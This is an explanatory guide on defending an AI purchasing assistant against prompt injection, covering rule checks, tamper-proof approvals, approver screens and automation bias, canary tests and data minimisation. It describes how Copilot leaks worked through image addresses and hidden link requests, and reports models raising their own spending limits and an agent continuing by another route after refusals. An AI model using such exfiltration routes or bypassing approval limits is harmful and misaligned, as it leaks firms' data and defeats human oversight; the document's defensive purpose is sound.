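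### What the rules cannot judge

The firm could add a rule that refers any order that is not the cheapest. This works well when suppliers publish prices in a structured catalogue and the products are identical. With written quotes, a model has usually extracted the prices, and hostile text may have affected them. Someone also has to decide whether two offers are equal, since one supplier may include a longer warranty and another may have delivered late twice last year. Code can compare such facts once they are in fields, but deciding how much an extra year of warranty is worth takes judgement.

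*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found the same limit in an experiment. With a fixed check in place, 2 of 156 attacks succeeded against a small open model and 12 of 156 against a larger one from the same family. All 14 successful attacks were on a single task, in which the attack falsified the content of an action that the rules permitted. The larger model complied with that injection more often. A firm can therefore work out from its rules which kinds of attack could succeed, but how often they succeed depends on the model. For what the rules cannot settle, the paper recommends human review whenever the action is severe or untrusted text has influenced the proposal.

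### How rule enforcement performs in tests

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule-based check on four models with AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which agents must often take legitimate details from outside documents. A model drafted the rules from descriptions of the tools, ordinary tasks and known attacks. Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying logical conditions, looked for cases where the rules would permit something they should not. People then reviewed the rules, which stayed fixed during the tests.

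Three other projects used τ²-bench, which simulates customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. The agent has to follow the company's written policy, refusing some requests and making permitted changes to the customer's records. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks each tool call against a policy written in Lean, a language for formal proofs. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) use a second model to track the conversation against a flowchart of the policy. They also tested ToolGuard, an earlier system based on fixed code. A different paper titled *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, a "decision gate" that combines code with a small model that answers yes-or-no questions.

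| Check | Benchmark and model | Failures, without / with check | Tasks completed, without / with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActGov | AgentDojo, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.1% / 0% of attacks succeeded | 87.8% / 75.5% |
| ActGov | AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 3.6% / 0% of attacks succeeded | 65.3% / 61.2% |
| ActGov | AgentDyn, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.6% / 0.7% of attacks succeeded | 76.7% / 60.0% |
| ActGov | AgentDyn, Qwen3.6-flash | 4.6% / 0.4% of attacks succeeded | 66.7% / 66.7% |
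| LeanGuard | τ²-bench, several models | At least 33 / 0 forbidden calls ran | 72.7% / 70.9% |
| ToolGuard | τ²-bench airline, GPT-5.4 | 13.5% / 3.1% of forbidden requests mishandled | 43.3% / 21.2% of permitted changes |
| PolicyGuide | τ²-bench airline, GPT-5.4 | 20.0% / 8.7% of attacks succeeded | 64.0% / 77.5% |
| JevAct | τ²-bench airline, GPT-4.1 | Not measured separately | 50.0% / 72.0% |

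ActGov stopped nearly every attack, but it reduced task completion by anywhere from zero to almost 17 percentage points. In four of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the loss exceeded Bhattarai and Vu's target of 10%. The rules also suited only the kind of task they were written for. When Zhang and colleagues used the AgentDojo rules on AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but DeepSeek V4 Pro completed only 10.0% of the ordinary tasks. A ready-made set of rules will probably block much of a purchasing department's legitimate work at first.

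ActGov's rules are deterministic, but a model supplies some of the facts they use. For example, a model decides whether a value came from an untrusted source by choosing from a short list of answers. An attacker who misled that model could get a bad order approved even if the rule was sound. The purchasing rules above avoid this problem because every fact they use comes from a database.

Explaining a denial to the agent can help it finish the task. When LeanGuard gave the agent the reason for a blocked call, the drop in task completion was too small to distinguish from chance. With a bare refusal, completion fell to 68.9%, a statistically significant drop. *Sapien* (2026) also returns denials to the agent so that it can correct itself, which spares people from reviewing every blocked call. In the laptop purchase, an agent that had entered 400 instead of 40 could correct the number and try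 again. The firm should still log the denials, because a run of them may mean that a quote contains hostile text.

PolicyGuide and JevAct increased task completion, mostly because their feedback helped the agents follow procedures. PolicyGuide raised the share of tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts from 42% to 62%, averaged over its three domains. But neither system provides the guarantee. PolicyGuide blocks the first unauthorised change but allows it if the agent immediately tries again, and it also lets calls through when the checking model fails. Kang and colleagues warn against using PolicyGuide as the only control on high-stakes actions. JevAct gives an agent two chances to revise a change to a record, after which the next proposal goes through unchecked. The check on an assistant that can order laptops should apply the same rules to every attempt.

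Ordinary code alone achieved 18 points of JevAct's 22-point improvement in the airline test. That result came from a single run of 50 tasks. In later tests of six models, with three runs per task, four became more reliable and two became less reliable. In JevAct's analysis of 101 incorrect calls, 42 passed every question derived from the airline's policy, because those questions did not cover what the customer had asked for. This is a good reason to compare an order with the employee's request as well as with company policy.

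*NOMOS* notes that writing each check by hand moves the bottleneck from the model to the person who writes the policy. Several projects therefore have a model draft the rules. Sapien's model writes a new set for each task before the agent starts work. That makes sense for tasks nobody anticipated, but a purchasing department already has written limits, and a person can code a dozen of them and review the result.

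### Using a second model as a checker

A second model could check things that fixed rules cannot. It might flag that the assistant rejected the $1,180 offer because of a claim that appears only in a competitor's quote. It can also compare warranties, or flag that a café with no stove has ordered eggs. This can be inexpensive. The model in JevAct cost less than a fifth of a cent per airline task, although PolicyGuide's cost about 40 cents per conversation.

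Such checkers sometimes block legitimate requests and sometimes miss violations. *AgentPolicyForge* tested several guard models on the same proposed calls. One blocked few legitimate requests but missed more violations, while another blocked many legitimate requests and still did not have the lowest attack success rate. A guard that the researchers trained for this task did better, but about 8% of attacks still succeeded.

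The checker may also read the same hostile text as the assistant, and Bhattarai and Vu point out that it then has the same difficulty separating instructions from data. Baracaldo describes an attack that got past three published guard systems based on language models. She advises against having a model guard itself, and Project Vend's manager model illustrates why.

These weaknesses matter less if the second model can only make the outcome stricter. It may change "allow" to "refer", but never "deny" or "refer" to "allow". If hostile text fools it, the rules still apply in full. Its mistakes then mainly cause unnecessary referrals, though people may also review proposals less carefully if they believe a model has already reviewed them.

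The firm can also give the second model only the fields extracted from the three quotes, as in a map-reduce design. If those fields are accurate, the model could then point out the $1,180 offer. With the full quotes, it could catch a false field, but it would also be exposed to whatever text produced that field.

### Testing the check with the worst proposals

Since the guarantee covers anything a model might output, the firm can test it without a model. In a test copy of the system, a script replaces the assistant, using the same login and tools, and submits the most damaging proposals the tester can think of. The script should record an acceptance for every proposal that the check refers to the approver, to show what would happen if the approver agreed to everything.

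With the pseudocode above, the results would include these:

| What the script tries | Expected result | What it would cost the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 400 laptops at $1,250 | Deny | Nothing |
| 40 laptops at $1,260 | Deny, because the total is $50,400 | Nothing |
| The same valid order twice | Allow one, deny the other | Nothing extra |
| 40 laptops while the supplier database is offline | Deny | A delay |
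| 400 laptops sent directly to the order system | Refusal, because the login lacks permission | $500,000 if the order goes through |
| 40 laptops at $1,250, ignoring the $1,180 offer | Allow | $2,800 |
| 40 laptops at $1 | Allow | A confused supplier and a delay |

The last row shows that the pseudocode lacks a minimum price. An order at $1 is unlikely to lose the firm money, but it shows that a wrong price can reach a supplier. The firm could refer any price below $1,140, which is 5% under the contract price. The direct order is the most important test, because it shows whether an order can bypass the check. Running the script against the check alone would not reveal this.

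A script tries only the cases its author thought of, but it can cover more if it generates values around each limit, such as 39, 40 and 41 laptops, and submits orders in different sequences or at the same time. Zhang and colleagues go further by using Z3 to search every combination of the values that their rules cover. But Z3 finds only violations of properties that someone has written down. If nobody has written that a laptop should cost more than $1, it won't flag a laptop priced at $1.

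Bhattarai and Vu recommend turning each successful attack into a permanent test. The firm should rerun all of these tests whenever it changes a rule, a tool or the assistant's permissions. The record should state the largest loss from each proposal that passed, so the firm can decide whether to tighten a rule, accept the loss or rely on the approver to catch such proposals.

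## Making human approval a real decision

When the fixed rules send an order to the head of procurement, the firm relies on her to notice problems the rules cannot detect, such as paying $2,400 too much by choosing the wrong supplier. For this to work, the order the firm places must be the one she approved, and nobody else should be able to approve it in her place. She also needs enough information and time to find any reason to refuse.

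### Tying the approval to the order

Many systems record an approval as a click or a line in a log, separate from the process that acts on it. Suppose the head of procurement approves 40 laptops at $1,180 each. Later that day, the assistant reads a revised quote and changes the draft to another supplier at $1,240 each. If the order system only checks for the word "approved" next to the request number, it sends an order she has never seen. The fixed rules don't catch the change, because both orders comply with them.

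*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that prevents this. At the start, software fixes the version of the approval policy that applies. It then collects the evidence for the approver, such as the request and the quotes, and keeps an exact copy. When the approver decides, the software adds a record to a ledger, which accepts new entries but never changes old ones. The record holds her identity, her decision, the policy version, references to the evidence and a hash of the order. The hash is a short code computed from the order's contents, and changing even one digit of the order produces a different code.

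A separate component, the commit adapter, sends the order. Only the adapter holds the credential, meaning the password or key that the order system accepts. Before using it, the adapter checks that:

- the process went through the approval step required for this kind of order;
- the approver decided under the policy version and ledger entries fixed at the start;
- the order about to go out has the same hash as the one she approved;
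- any shortcut, such as reusing an earlier decision, met its own conditions.

If any of these checks fails, the adapter blocks the order. On Monday afternoon, the new supplier and price would produce a different hash, so the morning's approval would no longer count and she would have to decide again.

The check on the approval step matters when a process has several routes. The laptop firm might send hardware orders to procurement but software subscriptions to a lawyer. An approval on one route must not count for the other, so the adapter compares the steps that ran with the permitted routes. The workflow software, not the model, supplies the list of steps that ran.

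If the head of procurement cuts the order to 38 laptops, the ledger records the original order, her change and the result, and the adapter sends only the result. After a network failure, the adapter might send the order again and the firm could buy the laptops twice. Each attempt therefore carries a code derived from the approval record, so that the order system can recognise a repeat if it supports such codes.

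All of this fails if the agent can access the credential. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code typically run commands with access to the user's credentials, so an agent could bypass the adapter. A purchasing assistant whose login can issue orders could do the same.

The evidence so far shows that such records are practical to build, but it does not show that they prevent bad orders. The researchers reconstructed them from 271,035 past cases in three public collections, covering code changes, translated articles and writing suggestions. Replaying the records reproduced the stored content in all 252,386 cases where the collections had kept it. The program that checks routes also made no errors on 999 artificial plans, some with deliberate faults.

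The researchers only replayed old data and did not run the design in a working business or compare it with an approval system already in use. None of the datasets included proof of the reviewers' authority, so the researchers tested the authority check with invented credentials. The design also covers only one approver per step, so a firm that wants two-person approval would have to extend it. Above all, a valid record proves that someone with authority approved this exact order, but that person may still have made a bad decision.

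### Keeping the agent out of the approval channel

The agent must not have access to the channel a person uses to approve its actions. That channel includes the approver's account, the device or inbox that receives her sign-in codes, and the settings that determine which orders need approval. In a test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, most models with such access raised their own spending limit at least once (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026, *I-HITL*).

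Instructions to the assistant are not enough to enforce this separation. The head of procurement should sign in to the order system with her own account, on a device where the assistant does not run, and confirm the order there. An email reply saying "approved" is not sufficient if the assistant can write emails in her name. The assistant may tell her that an order is waiting, but she should open the order system herself rather than approve from the message.

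Circle, which provides digital wallets for agents, similarly warns its customers never to give an agent unrestricted access to the email account that receives their one-time passwords, and tells them to enter the codes themselves.

### What the approver sees

An approver who sees only the model's summary can check little more than whether it sounds sensible. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company used a web-browsing agent for three tasks. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items, and the participant believed it, although the shopping cart contained only two.

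The task most like comparing quotes was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though a person supervised each one.

Many products show the approver even less than a summary. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of existing systems, found that the most common approval prompts carry the least information, often a single line with the raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports about agents that handle files, also criticises prompts that show a command but not its effect on the user's files. In purchasing, the equivalent would be asking someone to approve `create_order(supplier=2217, quantity=40, price=1240)`. The approver can see from this what the software will do, but not whether the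 firm is getting a good deal.

A better screen for the laptop order might contain the following:

| Part of the screen | Contents | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 40 laptops, budget $50,000 | The approved request |
| Proposed order | Supplier A, 40 at $1,240, total $49,600 | The exact order that will go out |
| Supplier A's quote | $1,240 each, delivery in three weeks | A's own quote, with a link |
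| Supplier B's quote | $1,180 each, delivery in three weeks | B's own quote, with a link |
| Supplier C's quote | $1,250 each, delivery in three weeks | C's own quote, with a link |
| What changed | The last laptop order went to supplier B | The firm's order history |
| Reason for referral | $2,400 above the lowest quote | Ordinary code |
| Model's explanation | "Supplier B cannot deliver in time" | The model, with a link to the passage it relied on |

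With only the summary, she would read that supplier A was the best choice because B would be late. This screen shows B's lower price and B's own delivery date beside that claim, and the link shows that the claim comes from A's quote. She can phone B to confirm the date, change the order and save the firm $2,400.

The quantity, budget and order history shown to the approver should come straight from the firm's records. The prices usually come from a model's reading of the quotes, so the approver needs links to the quotes to check them.

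People agree with a system's decision more often when they see it before forming their own, an effect called anchoring bias. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on this effect and recommends having reviewers record their own view first. For a large order, the screen could hide the model's choice until the head of procurement has picked a supplier, then show it and ask her to explain any difference. She may find this annoying, since early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on the machine.

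The model's explanation can mislead her too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated checker that never receives the agent's own explanations, so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. The checker performed worse in tests when Anthropic gave it the agent's messages and tool results. That finding concerns a model, but it is a reason to put the explanation below the quotes instead of at the top of the screen.

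The screen should also list earlier refusals of the same request. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee had refused several permission requests, but the agent continued by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent still respected the limit. If the head of procurement refuses an order on Tuesday and the assistant submits a similar one on Thursday, the screen should highlight the fields that differ. The same study suggests showing whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings when it cannot.

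*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends letting the approver approve, reject or modify a request. Without the option to modify, an approver who wants 38 laptops might accept 40 to avoid starting again. A modified order should go back through the fixed rules, because approvers can also make mistakes, such as typing an extra zero. The guide also recommends that the screen make clear that the agent will wait if nobody answers.

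Even a well-designed screen has limits. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three kinds of summary with another 12 people, then built an interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a final study of 12 people, users of the new interface spotted errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were also 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right.

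Those estimates are rough because the studies had so few participants. But the studies also suggest why errors get through. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The laptop assistant may have done so too, opening all three quotes and comparing delivery dates, and still have relied on a false sentence in one of them.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

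People tend to accept a system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. Long periods of supervision may make it worse. Mitchell and colleagues build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when the machine fails. A buyer who has not compared quotes herself for a year may no longer know what a laptop should cost.

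Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results, because a search engine returns documents for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, often partway through a complicated plan. Theirs is a position paper, and some of its evidence on lasting loss of skill is preliminary. The evidence that people approve requests without reading them is stronger.

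Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, criticises laws and policies that rely on people to correct a machine. In a survey of about 40 such policies, Green found that they depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, while the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight required. The policies also let vendors and government agencies avoid responsibility for harm, since they can always blame a human reviewer. Green proposes requiring an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public would then review the agency's case.

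Green writes about government, where an algorithm may affect someone's liberty or benefits, but a firm can apply the same standard to purchasing. The firm should have some evidence that its head of procurement catches bad orders before it relies on her to do so.

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work, so they seem to pay more attention to a whole plan than to a single command.

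To test whether people read the approval prompts, Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code in a test environment. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated checker, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. The testers also had less at stake than someone working on their own company's systems. But the testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, which should have made them more careful, and the decline over a session fits other research on fatigue.

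Some people stop answering prompts altogether. In the analysis of 290 reports about agents and files, 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Others click "always allow". According to the review of approval prompts, this is the most common way to reduce fatigue in commercial products and the worst for long-term security, because each click permanently expands what the agent may do.

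*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between a stream of prompts and a model that reviews actions for them, which they may have little or no control over. A product that learns from past approvals could make things worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than trust, so a product that treats it as a preference would learn to ask less often just when people had stopped reading.

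Most of this evidence comes from software developers. A head of procurement usually has fewer requests to consider, and each has a price attached, so she may do better, though none of these studies tested that.

There may also be better times to involve the head of procurement than the final approval. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, identifies four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning the work with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the result. In purchasing, the head of procurement could decide how to weigh price against delivery and warranty before the assistant opens any quotes. She would then review the result against her own criteria, which no supplier's text could have influenced.

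### Working out how much to review

Even a careful approver has limited time. In *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (Ford School, 2025), Green says human overseers "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. A firm can estimate the review workload before it decides which orders need approval.

Suppose the laptop firm places 2,000 orders in a month:

| Orders | Number | Average value | Total value | Review time each | Total time | Value reviewed per hour |
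|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,600 | $150 | $240,000 | 1 minute | 26.7 hours | $9,000 |
| Medium | 350 | $2,500 | $875,000 | 5 minutes | 29.2 hours | $30,000 |
| Large | 50 | $40,000 | $2,000,000 | 30 minutes | 25.0 hours | $80,000 |
| All | 2,000 | | $3,115,000 | | 80.8 hours | |

Reviewing everything takes about 81 hours, or nearly half of one person's working month. Reviewing only the medium and large orders takes 54 hours and still covers 92% of the value:

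($875,000 + $2,000,000) ÷ $3,115,000 ≈ 92%

Interruptions fall even further. Over 21 working days, the approver handles about 19 orders a day instead of 95. If her attention declines with repetition, as the testers' did, she should also review the remaining orders better once the small ones are removed.

However, the firm now spends $240,000 a month on orders that no one reads beforehand, so the fixed purchasing rules, including the running totals, have to protect this money. With prices capped at 5% above contract, the firm could overpay by at most $12,000 a month on goods worth $240,000 at contract prices.

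First orders from new suppliers and subscription renewals should go to the approver whatever their value. The calculation also leaves out changes to bank details, which a clerk still has to confirm.

The firm should also check a random sample of small orders afterwards. A 5% sample is 80 orders a month, which would take 80 minutes to review. If 20 of the 1,600 orders were bad, the chance of finding at least one would be about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The review can reveal a supplier that is repeatedly exploiting the same weakness, though it will not recover money already spent.

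Bindschaedler and colleagues set out what a firm should write down before it lets any rule skip human review: which cases the rule covers, what the automatic checks test, which faults they cannot detect, and how to reverse a mistake. Their test of a rule for translations shows why. The rule skipped review of short passages from supposedly low-risk sources that had passed automatic checks. In roughly 63% of the additional cases it skipped, the original human reviewer had made a different decision, usually by editing the text. A category can therefore look safe to the person writing the rule even though reviewers are still changing most of what is in it. The 63% is not an error rate, because an edit may be a matter of taste rather than a correction.

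### The case for fewer approvals

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, argue that a well-designed system should prove that most actions are safe from prompt injection and ask a person only about the rest. They say earlier tests of defences such as FIDES, which labels data as trusted or untrusted, overlooked this reduced need for approvals. Those tests allowed the defended agent no human approvals but compared it with an undefended agent that could take any action. In a real business, someone would have to approve the undefended agent's consequential actions.

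The paper proposes two measures of how much an agent relies on people. Human-in-the-loop load is the total number of approvals needed across the tasks the agent completes. TCR@*k*, short for task completion rate, is the share of all tasks the agent completes with at most *k* approvals each.

Suppose a purchasing assistant receives ten tasks. It completes six without approval, two with one approval each and one with three approvals, and it fails the last. Its load is 0 + 2 + 3 = 5. Its TCR@0 is 60%, TCR@1 is 80% and TCR@3 is 90%. A firm could calculate load and TCR from its own logs and see how many more tasks the assistant completes with each additional approval.

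Kolluri and colleagues also built Prudentia, an agent based on FIDES that receives the security policies in advance and can plan around them. For example, it can avoid reading an untrusted document when the task does not require it. They tested it on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini:

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
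| Basic agent with labels and policies | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

With the o4-mini model, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, although FIDES completed slightly more tasks when approvals were unlimited (75.7% against 73.2%). On WASP, a benchmark of browser tasks on simulated websites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. WASP was an easier test because the tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, and the agent did not need outside text to know what to do.

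Prudentia reduces approval requests partly by asking the user to endorse information instead of individual actions. If a colleague emails a list of ten supplies to reorder, an ordinary agent might ask for approval ten times. Prudentia can ask the user once to endorse the email, then treat its contents as trusted and complete all ten orders. But the endorsement also covers anything in the email that the user missed, so a firm should still apply its quantity and price rules to each order.

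The results show that better design can remove many approvals, but they do not measure how well people handle the remaining ones. The researchers did not observe any approvals and instead assumed that a person would stop every attack and accept every request in a successful task. The count also leaves out requests made during failed tasks, though these would take up an approver's time too. Both models are much older than the leading ones in 2026.

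Kolluri and colleagues say their method can replace human approval only in its role as a defence against attacks. It does not address a model's own mistakes, such as an extra zero in a quantity, so the firm would still need its purchasing rules. Prudentia would also still have to request human approval for some tasks, such as choosing between suppliers, because that choice depends on reading their quotes.

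Anthropic also reduces approvals by having a model check each action. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, this automated checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers approved 800 of the commands it blocked and caught only 6 that it allowed, so using both would have blocked 943, or just under 90%. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the checker missed 17%. Anthropic therefore says the checker does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

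These findings suggest that the laptop firm would do better to replace approvals with rules where it can before asking people to concentrate harder. The approver can then spend time on choices such as the one between suppliers A and B.

### Testing approvers with planted orders

The firm can plant bad orders to test whether its approvers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues call such planted errors canaries and regard a missed one as direct evidence that someone's judgement has declined. Anthropic's dangerous command was such a test, and it was harmless because only the text of the prompt changed.

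The firm should keep a list of the planted orders that neither the approver nor the assistant can read, and the component that sends orders should refuse everything on it. Before planting orders in the live system, the firm should confirm in a test copy that this works, so that a planted order that the approver misses does not become a real purchase.

A planted order should contain a fault that only a person is likely to notice. It could recreate the $2,400 overspend with different products and suppliers, or request low-priced laptops whose chargers do not fit the firm's sockets. An order for 400 laptops would be a poor choice, because the rules would stop it before anyone saw it. Planted orders should arrive at different times, including late in a long session, when the paid testers did worst.

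A few tests can make an approver look more reliable than she is. If she catches all 20 planted orders, the firm can be 95% confident only that she misses no more than about 14% of such faults, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. If she catches 60 out of 60, the limit falls to about 5%, but at five planted orders a month that would take a year. A high miss rate can show up sooner. An approver who misses 10% of such faults would miss three or more of the first five less than 1% of the time, so that result would suggest her true miss rate is higher.

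The firm should also count how many good orders each approver refuses, because an approver could pass every test by refusing everything. Between tests, review times can give a rough warning. An approver who starts approving $40,000 orders in 20 seconds is probably not reading the quotes.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an approver who misses a canary could be given a break, different duties or retraining. They also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers may use the data to judge performance, and that people may work towards the measure instead of the goal. The firm should tell approvers that it plants these orders and keep the results out of decisions about pay. When several people miss the same fault, the firm should examine the screen and the workload before it blames them. If they still miss the fault after the firm has improved both, it should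 stop relying on approval to catch it and either write a rule for it or take the model out of that step.

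## Keeping sensitive data out of databases and document collections the model can search

A purchasing assistant may have access to far more information than an order for 40 laptops requires, including old contracts, competing quotes and thousands of supplier records. An attacker who hijacks the model can try to make it disclose any of this. The head of procurement can still refuse a bad order, but she cannot undo a disclosure to a supplier. Removing unneeded data limits the damage even when an injection succeeds, because the model cannot disclose what neither it nor its tools can reach.

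### How a document gets into the model's input

Many assistants use a retrieval corpus, a collection of documents that software automatically searches for relevant passages to add to the model's input. Developers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

Before anyone asks a question, software copies the documents and splits them into passages, often a few hundred words long. An embedding model then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, for example, produces 1,536 numbers per passage. A vector database stores these lists in a searchable index, usually alongside the passages.

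When an employee asks what the firm paid for laptops last year, the software converts the question into an embedding too, and looks for the stored embeddings closest to it. A common measure of closeness between a question *q* and a passage *d* is cosine similarity:

similarity(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) ÷ (|*q*| |*d*|)

The software ranks the passages by this score, takes perhaps the top five, and inserts their text into the model's input next to the question.

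Nothing in the formula depends on who is asking. Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, point out that similarity determines which documents are relevant but not whether the user may read them. A question about laptop prices is close in meaning to last year's invoice, but also to a supplier's sealed bid and the memo that sets the budget. The firm has to refuse access separately, and it can do so at several points:

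| Step | What happens | How the firm can refuse access |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The firm receives or records information | Do not ask for it, or do not keep it |
| Splitting and embedding | Software copies documents into the index | Leave documents out, or replace sensitive values first |
| Search | Software finds the closest passages | Search only what this employee may read for this task |
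| Insertion | Software adds the passages to the model's input | Check each passage's permissions again and drop any that fail |
| Reply | The model writes an answer or calls a tool | Filter what leaves, although the model has already read the passage |

Excluding sensitive data at an earlier stage is more dependable. If the index does not contain a sealed bid, nobody has to write a correct search filter to protect it. Once the bid is in the model's input, only the model's resistance to prompt injection and the filters on its output protect the bid from an attacker.

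### Leaks that no approver sees

Requiring approval for purchases does not prevent leaks, because the model can disclose data while it is only reading or replying. For example, a supplier's quote could contain an instruction for the assistant to mention the firm's budget in its next email about delivery dates. No order exists yet, so the purchasing rules don't apply and the head of procurement has nothing to review. The firm could also require approval for outgoing emails, but data can leak through other channels.

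*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses such a leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's work email and files. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025. An attacker only had to send the employee an email containing instructions worded as ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the search could retrieve that email together with internal documents. The model then put confidential text into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the text to the attacker. Copilot could not send emails on its own, so requiring approval for outgoing emails would not have prevented the leak.

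In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that needed one click. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an employee clicking a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contained a hidden request. Copilot then followed the request as if the employee had typed it. In the demonstration, Copilot found an email with a security code in its subject line, and displaying the answer sent the subject line to the attacker. The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical.

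Six months later, a researcher at another security company, Cato Networks, published three more attacks on Copilot. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, calls them "zero-click" because the employee does not have to open the email or follow a link. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of press coverage, reports that data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic from that code, but the block failed.

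| Attack | What was in reach | What the researchers extracted | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Emails and files the employee could open | Internal data, in a proof of concept | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Emails, calendar entries and company files the employee could open | An email's subject line, including a security code | Complete when Varonis published in June 2026 |
| ReLeak | Work emails, chats and files | Private work data | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 |

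Microsoft had no evidence that anyone used EchoLeak against a real victim, and Cato's researchers know of no real use of ReLeak, so these cases can't establish how often such leaks happen. They do show that blocking one route for extracting data leaves others available. Each attack needed a different route, but much the same information was at risk because Copilot could still search whatever the employee could open.

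### What a successful injection can cost

A rough estimate of the yearly loss from leaks is:

expected loss = successful injections × records reachable × cost per record

Suppose one injection succeeds each year and each disclosed record costs the firm $100, an illustrative figure. If the assistant can reach all 50,000 supplier records, the annual loss is 1 × 50,000 × $100 = $5,000,000. If it can reach only the three suppliers that quoted for the laptops, the annual loss is 1 × 3 × $100 = $300. To achieve the same reduction with a more resistant model alone, the firm would need one against which an injection succeeded only about once in 16,700 years.

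Both results are upper bounds on the cost of the records themselves, because they assume that every successful attack discloses every record within reach. The SearchLeak demonstration extracted a single subject line, and an attacker might have to repeat such an attack many times to copy a database. The formula also omits fixed costs, such as an investigation that is needed even if only three records got out, so the real gap between the two designs is narrower than the calculated one.

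The formula works best for large collections of similar records, but a purchasing department also holds single facts that are worth far more than $100. One is the budget of $50,000 for 40 laptops, or $1,250 each. A supplier that would have offered $1,180 can raise its price to $1,250 if it learns the budget and expects no cheaper rival. The firm then pays an extra $70 per laptop, or $2,800 in total. The quote looks normal and the order complies with every purchasing rule, so the head of procurement has no reason to refuse it.

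A competitor's sealed bid can be just as valuable. Suppose supplier A intends to offer $1,120 and then learns that supplier B has offered $1,180. A can raise its offer to $1,175 and still win, which costs the firm $55 × 40 = $2,200. If A had planned to ask more than $1,180, the leak might lower the price this time, but B would lose an order it should have won and might not bid again.

In both examples, one record leaks. Cutting the number of records the model can search from 50,000 to three does not help if the budget is among the three, so the firm also has to ask what a supplier could do with each kind of information.

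### Removing data, from collection to deletion

The surest protection is not to hold the information at all. The payment card industry's data security standard, PCI DSS, has long forbidden merchants to keep a card's security code after the bank has authorised a payment, even in encrypted form. Someone who copies a shop's database should not find the codes there. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation applies a broader principle, data minimisation, which allows an organisation to process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. To follow this principle, the laptop firm could remove the question about the owner's date of birth from its supplier registration form.

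Spain's data protection authority gave similar advice after a company reported that an attacker's AI agent had logged in to its network, changed personal records and reached invoice data. According to Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026), the authority's deputy director listed minimising data and limiting access among the fundamentals that will still matter as attacks speed up. At that point, the authority had only the company's account of the breach.

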